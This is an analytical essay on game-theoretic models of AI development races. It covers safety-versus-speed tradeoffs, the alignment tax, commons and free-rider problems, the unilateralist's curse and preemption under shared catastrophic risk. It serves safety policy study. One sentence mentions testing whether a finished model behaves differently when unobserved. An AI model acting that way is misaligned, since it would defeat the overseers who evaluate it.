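Surprisingly, the danger rises down each column, as the teams know more. A team that knows nobody's capability can't tell whether cutting safety would change the outcome, so it has less reason to cut. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if that capability is low, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. If every team knows all the capabilities, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close, and this happens more often when skill is important.

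Armstrong and colleagues present this as a general rule in their abstract, but their results are more limited. Complete ignorance is always at least as safe as the alternatives, but knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own. With two teams, e at 0.5 and µ at 1, the chance of disaster is 42% if the teams know everything and 56% if each knows only its own capability. Complete ignorance also isn't really possible any more. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought it came close to describing the field, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Developers can now test their own models and their rivals' released ones, so the last two rows of the table are the relevant ones, and they don't differ much.

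The result also concerns only what teams know about each other's capabilities, not the assurance of a rival's restraint that players need in a stag hunt. Outside evaluators of the kind Amodei proposed could learn both how careful a company is and how far along it is. Publishing what they learn about its caution would help build trust, but revealing its progress could make a close race worse.

### When the better team can lose

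In Armstrong's model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. In their model of two states, a state whose score is ahead by d wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)).

The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the winner is random, and as m grows the model approaches Armstrong's, including the lead/e formula.

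The change matters most for equal rivals, whose equilibrium one can work out by hand. Suppose both have safety s, and one of them lowers its safety by a small amount t. Its chance of winning rises by mt/4, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But in the half of cases in which it would have won anyway, its chance of success falls by t. The gain and the loss balance when s = 2/(me). With e at 1, this gives:

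| Decisiveness (m) | Chance that a score lead of 0.2 wins | Chance of disaster between equal rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 0% |
| 4 | 69% | 50% |
| 20 | 98% | 90% |
| Highest score always wins | 100% | 100% |

So the prediction of certain disaster between equal rivals comes from assuming that a tiny advantage decides who wins. If luck matters enough, equal rivals take every precaution, even if they think losing is as bad as a disaster.

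States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety work to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information about capabilities is more dangerous than private information only in highly decisive races. In their main example, the change comes when the decisiveness parameter m reaches 6, at which point a state with a score lead of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time.

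The historical cases offered in support of the model are suggestive at best. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast the remaining work fairly well, and it spent heavily and accepted more risk. This fits the model's prediction that states cut corners once they think effort will reliably bring success. But the United States had also entered the war by then, which could also explain the added spending and risk.

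The missile race fits Emery-Xu and colleagues' model less well. They argue that the United States built missiles quickly in the late 1950s because it wrongly believed it was behind. By their own figures, it had 40 intercontinental missiles in 1961, when it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, and more than 1,000 by 1965. Most of the build-up came after the United States knew it was far ahead, when the model predicts that states compete less.

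In an extension, the loser's safety matters too, because rivals may run dangerous tests before anyone wins. If both states' precautions count equally, e is 0.9 and neither state knows its own or its rival's capabilities, each chooses a safety level 45% lower than when only the winner's precautions count, provided it chose less than complete safety in that case. Caution slows a state down as much as before but removes only half as much of the danger.

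### When rivals can wait

In Armstrong's model, the teams choose once and then one of them builds the AI. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can wait and learn. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Its knowledge grows by chance over time, and at the highest level of knowledge it can deploy without any risk of disaster. Waiting is therefore safe in itself, but the rival may win in the meantime.

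Safer technology can lead to more disasters. In an example with fairly low enmity (e = 0.3), one state starts a step ahead of the other. Each state deploys its most powerful version immediately if the risk of disaster from doing so is below about 17%. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard can wait. Above 20%, both can wait at first, and they use only the weaker version if the laggard catches up. Research that lowered the risk of each attempt from 21% to 16% would thus raise the total risk, because both states would rush.

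This argument against small safety improvements holds only under certain conditions. If enmity is high, the states are more likely to be using their most powerful versions already, in which case making those versions safer reduces the danger. Large enough improvements reduce it in any case. Stafford and colleagues also consider only the least dangerous equilibrium, which real rivals may not reach.

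In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a bigger lead always allows more safety, so a close race is the most dangerous kind. Stafford and colleagues also find this when enmity is moderate or the laggard has little chance of winning with its current technology. But when enmity is high and the laggard's technology is good enough to win, the laggard gambles on a version it doesn't understand well. If it caught up, it would know more and could get the same performance more safely, so a tie would be less dangerous than a gap. A government that wants to keep its country ahead for the sake of safety may therefore gain little safety from a modest lead over a hostile and capable rival.

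### Racing at a loss

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that split limited resources between speed and safety, rather than starting with a fixed capability that safety work reduces. When the same total resources are divided among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, which raises the risk of doom once AGI arrives. The model also has a critical number of firms above which they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

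In a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win. As a made-up example, suppose four rivals will race whatever a fifth firm does, with a 30% chance of a disaster in which the fifth firm would lose 10. If the fifth firm stays out, its expected payoff is −3. If it joins, the chance of disaster rises to 31%, but it has a one-in-five chance of coming first, and winning without a disaster is worth 3. Its expected payoff is then about −2.7, so it joins. But even if it were certain to come first, its expected payoff would be about −1, so it would prefer that nobody built AGI.

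The argument works only if the extra firm adds little danger. In this example, the firm should stay out if joining would raise the chance of disaster by more than about 4 percentage points. An executive who says the race would be just as dangerous without his company is claiming that this increase is about zero, which is harder to believe if the company is near the front.

In this model, more resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner. With few firms, the extra resources can also make it safer, because firms spend some of them on safety, but above the critical number of firms they make it more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can sometimes gain by credibly committing to slower and safer development, because its rivals then slow down as well. In Armstrong's model, with capabilities known, a leader that commits to more safety than lead/e loses to a less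 careful rival. So whether unilateral caution slows rivals or lets one of them win depends on how the model relates safety to winning.

### What safety work costs in speed

All these models assume that taking more care means moving more slowly. Evolutionary models of the race, in which more successful strategies spread, assume this too. In *To regulate or not* (2019), for example, unsafe developers are faster by definition. The results depend heavily on how much safety slows a team down. In Armstrong's model, a smaller slowdown is equivalent to a higher µ. If complete safety sets a team back by a tenth of the range of capabilities instead of half, µ is 10 instead of 2, and the chance of disaster for two teams with e at 1 and known capabilities falls from 42% to about 10%.

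Researchers call what developers give up for safety the alignment tax or safety tax, and they usually measure it as the capability a model loses when developers train it to behave safely. The tax can vary a lot between models. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) tested the same kind of alignment adjustment on two small models. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B lost about 17 points on a test of school mathematics, while Meta's Llama 3.1-8B lost about 2 and improved slightly on a broad test of knowledge. Their truthfulness scores rose by roughly 5 and 7 points, respectively.

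Surveys differ on whether the tax is unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as an inevitable loss of general performance. It cites one study in which stronger safety training weakened a reasoning model's other abilities more, and others in which remedies reduced the loss without removing it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that the existing studies measure different things and don't justify assuming that a loss is unavoidable. This second conclusion seems better, given how differently the two small models responded.

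Some safety methods appear to require little sacrifice. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding synthetic text to the data a model first learns from, and reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities. The method needs no new algorithm, and the paper notes that developers are more likely to adopt safety techniques that are simple and barely reduce capabilities. If so, anyone judging by the methods already in use will probably underestimate the sacrifice safety requires, because developers have left out the methods that demand more.

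Lost test points also don't measure lost time. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) suggests connecting the two by expressing a drop in capability as an equivalent amount of training compute, for a fixed level of safety. That would be closer to what the race models require, but it would still leave out the weeks a developer spends testing a finished AI model.

The time a lab would save by cutting safety work has been calculated but not measured. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human experts in every field. In the model, a lab at full speed puts 50% of its compute into capability research and 5% into safety, and the period lasts 18 months. Halving the research share lengthens the period to only 22.1 months. By the same formula, doubling the safety share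 by moving another 5% of the lab's total compute from capability research would lengthen it by less than three weeks.

The delay is short partly because Gan assumes that research has diminishing returns to compute and that a lab's total compute doubles every six months, so a slower lab has more to work with later. If total compute stopped growing, halving the research share would delay the end to about 25 months. The lab could also take the extra safety compute from the 45% that serves customers, giving up revenue instead of speed.

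But devoting compute to safety removes only some of the risk. In Gan's baseline, imposing a safety share of 25% on every lab lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%. Half of the ordinary growth in safety knowledge takes only time, not dedicated compute, so a lab in a hurry can't speed up that half by adding compute. All of these figures are assumptions or follow from assumptions, but they suggest that a developer could do considerably more safety research without falling far behind, and that waiting for the results would set it back more.

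Some safety work even helps a developer compete. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training, grew partly out of safety research and made language models much more useful as assistants. It can reduce other abilities, such as translation and reading comprehension, but customers have clearly preferred the result. Armstrong's model subtracts safety from a team's score, which is wrong for work of this kind. If safety adds to the score, even a team that cares only about winning will choose as much of it as it can. Competition then threatens mainly the work that customers don't notice, such as spending several more weeks checking whether a finished model would behave differently when nobody was watching.

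## Shared risk as a tragedy of the commons

A developer that skips several weeks of testing keeps all the time it saves, but other people share the danger it adds. *The Tragedy of the Commons*, by the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968), describes a similar problem on an imagined pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal gets all the proceeds from selling it, which he values at nearly +1. The extra grazing harms every herdsman, so his own share of the damage is only a fraction of −1. He therefore keeps adding animals, as do the other herdsmen, and together they ruin the pasture.

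Hardin opened his essay with the nuclear arms race, which two scientists had called a dilemma with no technical solution. He thought the overuse of commons had no technical solution either, and that appeals to conscience would fail because they would favour people without one. His remedies were private property or, where nobody can fence the resource, "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes and parking fines.

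In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) made a related argument about groups whose members all want a good that none of them can be excluded from, such as a higher wage for a whole trade. Each member benefits whether or not they contribute, so each has reason to leave the contributing to others. How strongly this affects the outcome depends on the group. In a "privileged" group, at least one member gains so much that it would provide the good alone. In an "intermediate" group, no member would do so, but the group is small enough that members notice whether others contribute. Olson thought the outcome in such a group was indeterminate. In a large, "latent" group, no single contribution makes a noticeable difference, and members contribute only if they are individually compelled or rewarded.

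The few companies at the frontier of AI look like an intermediate group, for which Olson's theory doesn't predict failure. The billions of people whom an AI disaster would harm are a latent group. Together they have far more at stake than the companies do, but they can hardly organise except through governments.

Olson classes a group as intermediate if its members notice each other's conduct. AI companies notice a rival's new product at once, but not the tests the rival skipped before releasing it. Olson accepted that a group could make contributions more noticeable by publicising them. Outside evaluators could publicise companies' safety work in this way.

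### What AI developers have in common

One possible commons in AI is the world's tolerance for accidents. Governments and the public may put up with a few serious failures before they restrict the whole industry, and each careless company uses up some of that patience. This tolerance and public trust both resemble a pasture fairly closely, because overuse depletes them, they recover slowly, and careful users lose along with careless ones. After Chernobyl, people who distrusted nuclear power also distrusted the operators with good records.

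Another candidate for the commons is the total risk that a society will accept. If a society would accept a 1% chance of catastrophe from AI, two developers that each add half a percentage point use up the allowance. But this commons exists only if somebody sets the limit and measures each developer's share, and so far nobody does either.

The analogy is weaker for catastrophic risk itself, because nobody withdraws risk from a stock. Hardin's account of pollution, in which people put something harmful into the commons, fits better. But a catastrophe might come without warning, whereas people who share a river or pasture can see the water gradually get dirtier or the cattle get thinner, and change their rules in time.

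The commons model describes the shared harm well, but it treats the gain from racing as fixed, when that gain may depend on what rivals do. A developer may race mainly to be first, whereas a herdsman doesn't care whether he adds his animal before or after his neighbour.

### The arithmetic of shared harm

Suppose a developer gains b by racing and adds expected harm h, which N parties share equally. It bears only h/N of the harm itself, so racing pays whenever b is greater than h/N. The group as a whole loses whenever h is greater than b. Between these limits, when h/N < b < h, each developer races although the group would be better off if it didn't. (With Hardin's own figures, an animal worth 1 does damage of 1 and the group breaks even. The tragedy requires more damage than that.)

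If racing gains a developer b = 10 and causes h = 30 in harm, split equally among five developers, then a developer that races bears only 6 of the harm it causes and has a net gain of 4. But when all five race, each gains 10 and bears 30 in harm, 6 from each of the five, for a net loss of 20.

| Who shares the harm | Own share of the harm | Net gain from racing | Result for each if all race | Game |
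|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 developers | 15 | −5 | −20 | Harmony |
| 5 developers | 6 | +4 | −20 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10 developers | 3 | +7 | −20 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5 developers and 20 outsiders | 1.2 | +8.8 | +4 | Deadlock |

With two developers, each bears enough of the harm it causes that it holds back regardless of what the other does. The temptation to race appears once there are more than three developers, and it grows with each one added.

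The last row matters most for AI companies. Outsiders bear four-fifths of the harm, so the five developers do better when they all race than when they all hold back, even though society loses because racing does 150 of harm for a gain of 50. The second proposition in the case for racing, that all the developers would prefer mutual restraint, is therefore false in this case. The companies would have no reason to want an agreement, and if they signed one to please the public, they would all be glad to see it fail. With these numbers, the developers prefer racing to mutual restraint whenever outsiders bear more than two-thirds of the harm.

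Much of the harm from AI probably falls on outsiders. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), an analysis written at OpenAI, gives the example of software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Its mistakes hurt defendants rather than the courts that buy it. The paper also points out that a company can't pay for damage greater than everything it owns, and that future generations can't penalise it at all.

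Outsiders also share in the benefits of AI, which limits how far the arithmetic applies. If faster progress gave them benefits worth more than 20 for each developer that raced, through better medicine or cheaper services, racing would be good for society in this example.

Dividing by N also assumes that the total harm is fixed, so each party's share shrinks as the number of parties grows. Lost revenue after a public backlash might work that way, but extinction does not, because each person who dies loses just as much however many others die. If racing adds 1.2 percentage points to the chance of a disaster in which a developer would lose 1,000, the developer expects to lose 12 and gain only 10, regardless of the number of developers. Adding developers would not by itself make a selfish developer more reckless, but it would still take too much risk, because it would accept up to one added percentage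 point and ignore everyone else's losses.

### Three ways risks combine

The table assumes that total harm is the sum of the harm each developer causes, which is reasonable for ordinary accidents that each reduce public trust in the industry. One company's restraint then does the same amount of good whatever the others do, so its best choice doesn't depend on how much it trusts them.

Catastrophic risks add up in this way only while they are small. If the other developers already create a 50% chance of disaster, one more whose work carries an independent 10% chance raises the total only to 55%, because the disaster it might cause may happen anyway. Each additional racer therefore adds less risk than the one before, whereas each additional animal on a pasture does more damage. Suppose a developer gains 10 from racing and loses 150 in a disaster. If the existing risk is negligible, racing adds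 10 percentage points, an expected loss of 15, so the developer holds back. If the existing risk is 50%, racing adds only 5 points, an expected loss of 7.5, so it races. The developers are then in a stag hunt, where each does best to hold back if the others do and to race if the others race.

Some dangers depend on the least careful developer, which economists call a weakest-link problem. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes research groups that could each release an AI system able to do biological research. If such a system could help someone make a weapon, the group least worried about this risk may decide the outcome for everyone, since one release is enough.

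Suppose one careless developer is enough to cause the full harm of 150 that five racing developers cause in the table, or 30 for each of them. A developer that races alone gets 10 − 30 = −20, and if nobody races it gets 0. If somebody else is racing, it gets −20 by racing too and −30 by holding back. This is another stag hunt. By the trust formula for such games, a developer should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that all four others will. If the others decide independently, each must be about 76% likely to hold back for the chance to be that high. With ten developers, and the same loss of 30 for each, the figure is 89%. An agreement not to race that only four of the five developers keep achieves almost nothing here, whereas it removes four-fifths of the harm when the harms add up.

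In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, only the precautions of the team that finishes first matter. That could be true of losing control of a new kind of system, if the first one either causes the disaster or prevents later ones from doing so. With the same numbers, a front-runner that nobody could catch would get −20 from racing and 0 from holding back, so it would hold back without any agreement. If a rival is racing and close enough to overtake it, the front-runner loses 10 by holding back and prevents none of the harm, so it races as well. An agreement then has to include only the developers close enough to take the lead, and can leave out a careless company far behind until it catches up.

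These differences partly explain why people disagree about whether a pause by a few leading companies would be worthwhile. People who worry mainly about losing control of the most advanced system can reasonably support one, while those who worry mainly about terrorists using freely available models can reasonably think it wouldn't be worthwhile unless the companies that release such models also took part.

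### Free-riding on safety research

With safety research, by contrast, one company bears the cost and all of them share the benefit. Suppose a project costs 10 and would reduce the expected losses of each of five companies by 6, provided that whoever does it publishes the results. The companies would gain 30 between them, but none would pay 10 to save itself 6. Each would rather wait for another to do the work and assign its own researchers to making its models more capable.

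If one company expects to save 12, it will pay for the whole project itself and the others will get the results for free. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. He explained in his dictionary article *collective action* (2008) that once the member with the most at stake has provided as much as it wants for itself, the others may have no reason to add anything. A large company with a reputation to protect might therefore do a disproportionate share of the research, though still less than would be best for the group.

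A company normally loses when a rival copies its discoveries, but safety research can be an exception. If a rival's accident would hurt the company too, it has some reason to publish its safety methods so that the rival can use them. When the least careful developer determines the total risk, the company might even gain by helping its rivals adopt them. But published methods still take time and effort to use, so a company can read a paper on testing models for dangerous behaviour and still decide not to spend three weeks on the tests.

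Askell and colleagues recommended joint safety research partly because it would show each company what the others were working on. In 2019 they found little active collaboration between institutions, despite the field's openness about its results. One obstacle was that results and code can be hard to separate from a company's product plans, especially for methods that make a model both safer and more useful.

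### Small groups and thresholds

LaCroix and Mohseni (2020), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, modelled AI researchers who can follow or ignore an ethical norm. A population of 100 divides into groups, and each researcher starts with an endowment of 1. Those who follow the norm give up a fraction c of it. If enough members of a group follow the norm, nobody loses anything more. If too few do, then with probability r everyone in the group loses a fraction m of the endowment. Researchers tend to copy those who are doing better.

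Cooperation spreads more easily when it takes less of the endowment, when r × m is high, and when groups are small. Group size matters because a researcher's cooperation changes the outcome only if the group would otherwise be exactly one cooperator short. If half the group must cooperate and each of the other members does so with probability one half, the chance of this is 37.5% in a group of four and about 18% in a group of twenty. With r × m at 0.5, cooperating is worth up to about 19% of the endowment in the group of four and 9% in the group of twenty.

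LaCroix and Mohseni concluded that it is better to establish norms in small, decentralised groups, such as individual laboratories, than through worldwide agreements. They also advised against combining many demands in one proposal, because people who reject one demand may reject the whole proposal. Their advice about proposals seems sound for agreements between companies too, but their preference for small groups doesn't carry over to shared risk, because in the model each group suffers only from its own failure. A laboratory with excellent norms would gain little safety from them if a careless laboratory elsewhere could cause a worldwide disaster.

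The model also has no prize for finishing first, and LaCroix and Mohseni offered its results only as tentative hypotheses. They suggested that, since behaviour depends on perceived risk, overstating the danger might do less harm than understating it. This suggestion deserves particular caution, because people who discover the exaggeration may believe the next warning less.

### When everyone means well

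Selfishness is not the only thing that can make a group take too much risk. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered agents who all want what is best for everyone but make honest mistakes. Each can take some action alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. If the action is in fact harmful, and each of n agents has an independent probability q of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the probability that at least one goes ahead is

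1 − (1 − q)^n.

In the paper's example, the harm is as large as the typical error in an agent's estimate, which makes q, the chance that any one agent acts, about 16%. The chance that at least one agent acts is then 29% with two agents, 50% with four, and 82% with ten. The chance rises with group size even though no agent is biased, because the most optimistic one decides for everyone, much as the bidder who most overestimates an item tends to win an auction.

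A developer deciding whether a model is safe enough to release is in this position if it cannot reverse the release. Bostrom and colleagues recommended that agents share their evidence, hold a vote, or require a higher estimate of an action's value before acting. In a version of the example where actions are as likely to be good as bad, a lone agent should act whenever its estimate is above zero, but an agent in a group of four should act only if its estimate is above 1, the size of a typical error. A company that thinks a release is barely worth the risk, and knows that three equally well-informed rivals have held back similar models, should therefore hold back too.

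The same formula applies when any one agent can block something that requires everyone. If a worthwhile pause requires all five developers, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the pause has a 41% chance of failing.

The formula overstates the effect of adding developers if their errors are not independent. AI companies read the same research and use similar tests, so they may all be wrong together. If their errors were identical, the chance of a mistake would stay at q however many developers there were. Developers may also be biased towards action. Bostrom and colleagues noted that people who think an action harmful may stop trying to become able to do it, so a vote among those who can do it would favour the optimists. Someone convinced that superintelligence is too dangerous to build is unlikely to run a company that is building it.

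*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* concedes that it is not clear whether more conformity would have improved history, since mavericks and whistleblowers have often done good. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, treats this concession as a serious weakness. The concession seriously weakens the case for a general rule against acting alone, but it matters less where a single mistake could be both enormous and irreversible, because the successes of past mavericks don't show that the world could survive such a mistake.

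### When users govern themselves

Askell and colleagues listed five conditions that make AI companies more likely to cooperate. Four concern payoffs: companies gain more from mutual cooperation (high R, or "shared upside"), lose less if they cooperate and others don't (high S, or "low exposure"), gain less by defecting while others cooperate (low T, or "low advantage"), and do worse if everyone defects (low P, or "shared downside"). The fifth is trust that the others will cooperate.

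Askell and colleagues define a collective action problem loosely, as one in which each agent thinks defecting is in its interest given what it expects the others to do. That definition covers stag hunts as well as prisoner's dilemmas. Their advice to correct mistaken beliefs and open AI development to outside scrutiny works best in a stag hunt, while the rewards and penalties they recommend can help in either game. They suspect that drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers make them bear more of the cost of unsafe products. In the arithmetic above, these pressures raise the developer's own share of h.

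Hardin assumed that people sharing a resource could not restrain themselves without private property or coercion. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that many do. Her cases included mountain meadows in Switzerland, village forests in Japan, and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines, which their users had managed for generations. She found no single set of rules that worked everywhere, but the lasting systems shared eight features. The right-hand column below is a judgement about today's frontier companies.

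| Feature of lasting commons | Do the frontier companies have it? |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Partly. Few companies can afford to build frontier models, but new ones can enter |
| Rules that suit local conditions and match benefits to contributions | No. A company that takes more risk doesn't have to do more for safety |
| A say in the rules for most of those affected by them | Partly. Companies write their own safety policies, with little say for the public |
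| Monitors who check the resource and the users | Partly. Outsiders test some models, and Anthropic has promised evaluators deeper access |
| Penalties that increase with the seriousness of the breach | No. Companies have no agreed way to punish each other |
| Cheap and quick ways to settle disputes | No |
| Governments that accept the users' right to organise | Doubtful, because of antitrust law |
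| Layers of organisation, from local to large-scale | Barely. International rules are weak |

The companies fully meet none of Ostrom's eight design principles, though they could adopt several without a treaty. According to *Ostrom Design Principles*, a page from the Ostrom Workshop, the research centre she co-founded, failed commons usually lacked these features. That supports her list, but it doesn't prove that adopting the features would make a commons last.

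AI is likely to pose a harder problem, for two reasons. Ostrom's villagers could see the state of their meadows and had generations to adjust their rules, whereas AI companies can't observe the chance of a catastrophe directly and may have only a few years. The villagers also suffered from their own overuse. If most of the harm from AI falls on outsiders, the companies could govern themselves effectively and still accept far more risk than the public would.

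Other hazardous industries have had mixed results with self-regulation. Askell and colleagues compared Responsible Care, a programme run by American chemical companies, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which nuclear operators inspect one another's plants. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. Askell and colleagues suggested that this may be because a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, can monitor it and impose meaningful penalties.

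## First-mover advantage and the fear of being second

Unlike Hardin's herdsman, a developer that gains mainly by being first may have to act earlier than it would like to beat a rival. Economists call this preemption. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) analysed it for two firms that can each adopt a new technology whenever they choose. For example, suppose a machine gets cheaper by 10 a year, and the first firm to install it will earn 30 more than the second. Either firm would buy the machine up to three years early to be first, so the purchase moves forward until the extra cost equals the 30, and the leader ends up no better off than the follower. This happens only if the gain from going first is large enough. Otherwise both firms can wait and adopt together at the late date that suits them best.

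### Why the cost of a disaster drops out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, adds a shared disaster to this kind of race. Two developers compete to deploy AGI. The one that deploys first is the leader and pays an investment of I. With probability π the system works safely and produces a value of V, of which the follower gets a share f. (Tan writes S for this share, but S already stands for the sucker's payoff.) If the system isn't safe, there is a disaster that costs each developer D. The expected payoffs are:

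- Leader: (1 − f)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: fπV − (1 − π)D

The term (1 − π)D is in both lines, so the disaster makes no difference to a developer that compares leading with following. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. Leading is better than following whenever V is above

I / [π(1 − 2f)].

Suppose the investment is 10, the chance of safe deployment is 50%, and the follower gets nothing. Leading then beats following once AGI is worth more than 20, whether a disaster would cost 100 or 1,000. But the leader's own expected payoff is positive only if V is above

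[I + (1 − π)D] / [π(1 − f)],

which is 120 if a disaster costs 100 and 1,020 if it costs 1,000.

Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region". If AGI is worth 60 and a disaster means a loss of 100, the leader expects to lose 30 and the follower 50. A developer that is sure its rival is about to deploy will therefore deploy first, even though it expects a loss. A worse disaster raises the upper threshold but leaves the lower one at 20, so the region gets wider. Tan concludes that the size of the catastrophe can't deter the race. For the same reason, he expects little from a "warning shot", a smaller disaster that convinces everyone a large one is possible.

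The probability of a disaster doesn't cancel in the same way, because an unsafe deployment also destroys the prize. If π falls from 50% to 10%, the lower threshold rises from 20 to 100. So even in Tan's model, a warning shot could slow the race if developers learned from it that their safety methods usually fail.

### The developer that thinks itself safer

Tan also considers a developer that believes it is more careful than its rival, as several company heads have said of their own companies. If it puts its own chance of safe deployment at π₁ and its rival's at π₂, and the follower gets no share, leading is better than following by

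π₁V − I + (π₁ − π₂)D.

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium", the value of keeping the decision from a less careful developer. It grows with D, so a worse disaster now gives the developer more reason to hurry. Suppose D is 100, and the developer gives itself a 50% chance of avoiding disaster and its rival 40%. The premium is then 10, which covers the whole investment, so the developer would rather lead than follow even if AGI were worth nothing. If D is 1,000, an advantage of one percentage point is enough. The people who most fear AGI can therefore have the strongest reason to build it quickly, provided they trust themselves slightly more than they trust their competitors.

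The formula also implies that a developer should sometimes not try to lead, which Tan doesn't discuss. A developer that gives itself 50% and its rival 60% should try to lead only if AGI is worth more than 40 when the loss from a disaster is 100, or more than 220 when the loss is 1,000. Good evidence about which developer is safer could therefore slow down the less careful one. Without such evidence, each can believe that it is the safer one.

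### If neither deploys

Tan's preemption threshold covers only leading and following, and in both cases somebody deploys AGI. If both developers wait instead, neither invests and there is no disaster, so each gets 0. When AGI is worth 60 and a disaster means a loss of 100, the leader gets −30, so a developer that expects its rival to wait should wait too. Tan doesn't draw this conclusion, but it follows from his payoffs that mutual waiting can be an equilibrium throughout the suicide region.

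With one more assumption, the standard names for games apply. Suppose that when both try to deploy, each has an even chance of being first. If a disaster costs 100, the payoffs are:

| Value of AGI | T: deploying while the rival waits | R: both wait | P: both try to deploy | S: waiting while the rival deploys | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −55 | 0 | −52.5 | −50 | Harmony |
| 60 | −30 | 0 | −40 | −50 | Stag hunt |
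| 200 | 40 | 0 | −5 | −50 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 300 | 90 | 0 | 20 | −50 | Deadlock |

The game is a stag hunt from 20 to 120, which is exactly the suicide region, and a prisoner's dilemma from 120 to 220. Above 220, both developers would rather have a race than a world without AGI.

A worse disaster raises the upper two boundaries. If D rises from 100 to 1,000, two developers with an AGI worth 200 move from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and each should wait if it is at least 10% sure that the other will. With an AGI worth 60, the trust they need falls from 25% to 2%. So the size of a catastrophe can deter deployment after all, much as it does in the RAND model once the downside of racing exceeds its advantage. A warning shot that raised everyone's estimate of D could make restraint considerably easier. Trust remains the obstacle near the top of the stag-hunt region, where each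 developer has to be 82% sure that the other will wait if D is 100 and AGI is worth 110.

Tan finds that the prospect of a more destructive war deters a nuclear first strike, but the prospect of a worse disaster doesn't deter a developer from deploying AI. The conclusions differ largely because he makes opposite assumptions about the rival. In his nuclear formula, a state that doesn't strike survives and gets 0, because the threat of retaliation holds its rival back. In his AI formula, a developer that doesn't deploy gets the follower's payoff, because its rival goes ahead. Tan defends his choice by saying that he is modelling a race already under way, in which acceleration is the rival's default. If a developer is certain that its rival will accelerate, he is right that the size of the disaster shouldn't affect its decision. But people who say that nobody can slow down are trying to establish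 that the rival will go ahead, so they can't use a model that assumes it.

The table probably understates the value of waiting. In Tan's model, the chance of an unsafe deployment halves at regular intervals as research continues. If two developers with an AGI worth 60 wait until that chance is down to 10%, and each then has an even chance of deploying first, each expects to gain 12, whereas each expects to lose 40 if both try to deploy now.

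On the other hand, mutual waiting may not last if both developers know that one of them will eventually deploy. Suppose the value of AGI is certain to climb steadily from 60 to 200, with safety unchanged at 50%. At 200, either developer would deploy even if the other held back, so both would try, and each would expect −5. That is better than the −30 expected from deploying at 60, so neither wants to deploy then. But a developer that moved slightly early, at 199, would get almost 40. Its rival can foresee this and move earlier still, and the same reasoning repeats until the deployment date reaches the point where AGI is worth only 20. This is the logic of Fudenberg and Tirole's race, and it supports Tan's conclusion better than the cancellation alone. Tan compares payoffs at a single moment and leaves the timing of deployment to later research.

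The backward creep happens only if deployment is certain and a developer can deploy before its rival notices and responds. Uncertainty about the value of the prize can also stop it. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* models two firms in a growing market. If demand fluctuates enough, the only equilibrium is for both firms to invest together at the date that is best for society. The model doesn't include catastrophe, but it shows that a race to be first isn't inevitable even between rivals who can move at any time.

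### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. The first is a liability that falls only on the leader. Before deploying, a developer would have to put money into escrow or a catastrophe bond, and would forfeit the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. The developer has to pay in advance because nobody could collect after an existential disaster. If the sum at stake is X and the follower gets no share, the preemption threshold rises from I/π to [I + (1 − π)X]/π.

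If a disaster costs 100, a liability of 100 raises the threshold from 20 to 120, the value at which deployment is worth its risk to the leader. Tan recommends a liability of twice the cost of a disaster, which raises the threshold to 220, the value at which deployment is worth its risk to both developers together. If harm to outsiders also counts, the liability should be even larger.

Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe as collateral. He expects the scheme to work best for disasters that people would survive, and notes that smaller sums would also help. In the example, a liability of 20 doubles the threshold to 40. In his formula, a developer loses the money only if its system proves unsafe, but in his description it loses the money for any uncertified deployment. A guaranteed loss of 100 would deter as much as the 200 in the formula. Either way, the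 scheme depends on certifiers who can recognise an unsafe system, and on an authority that both developers obey, which rival states lack.

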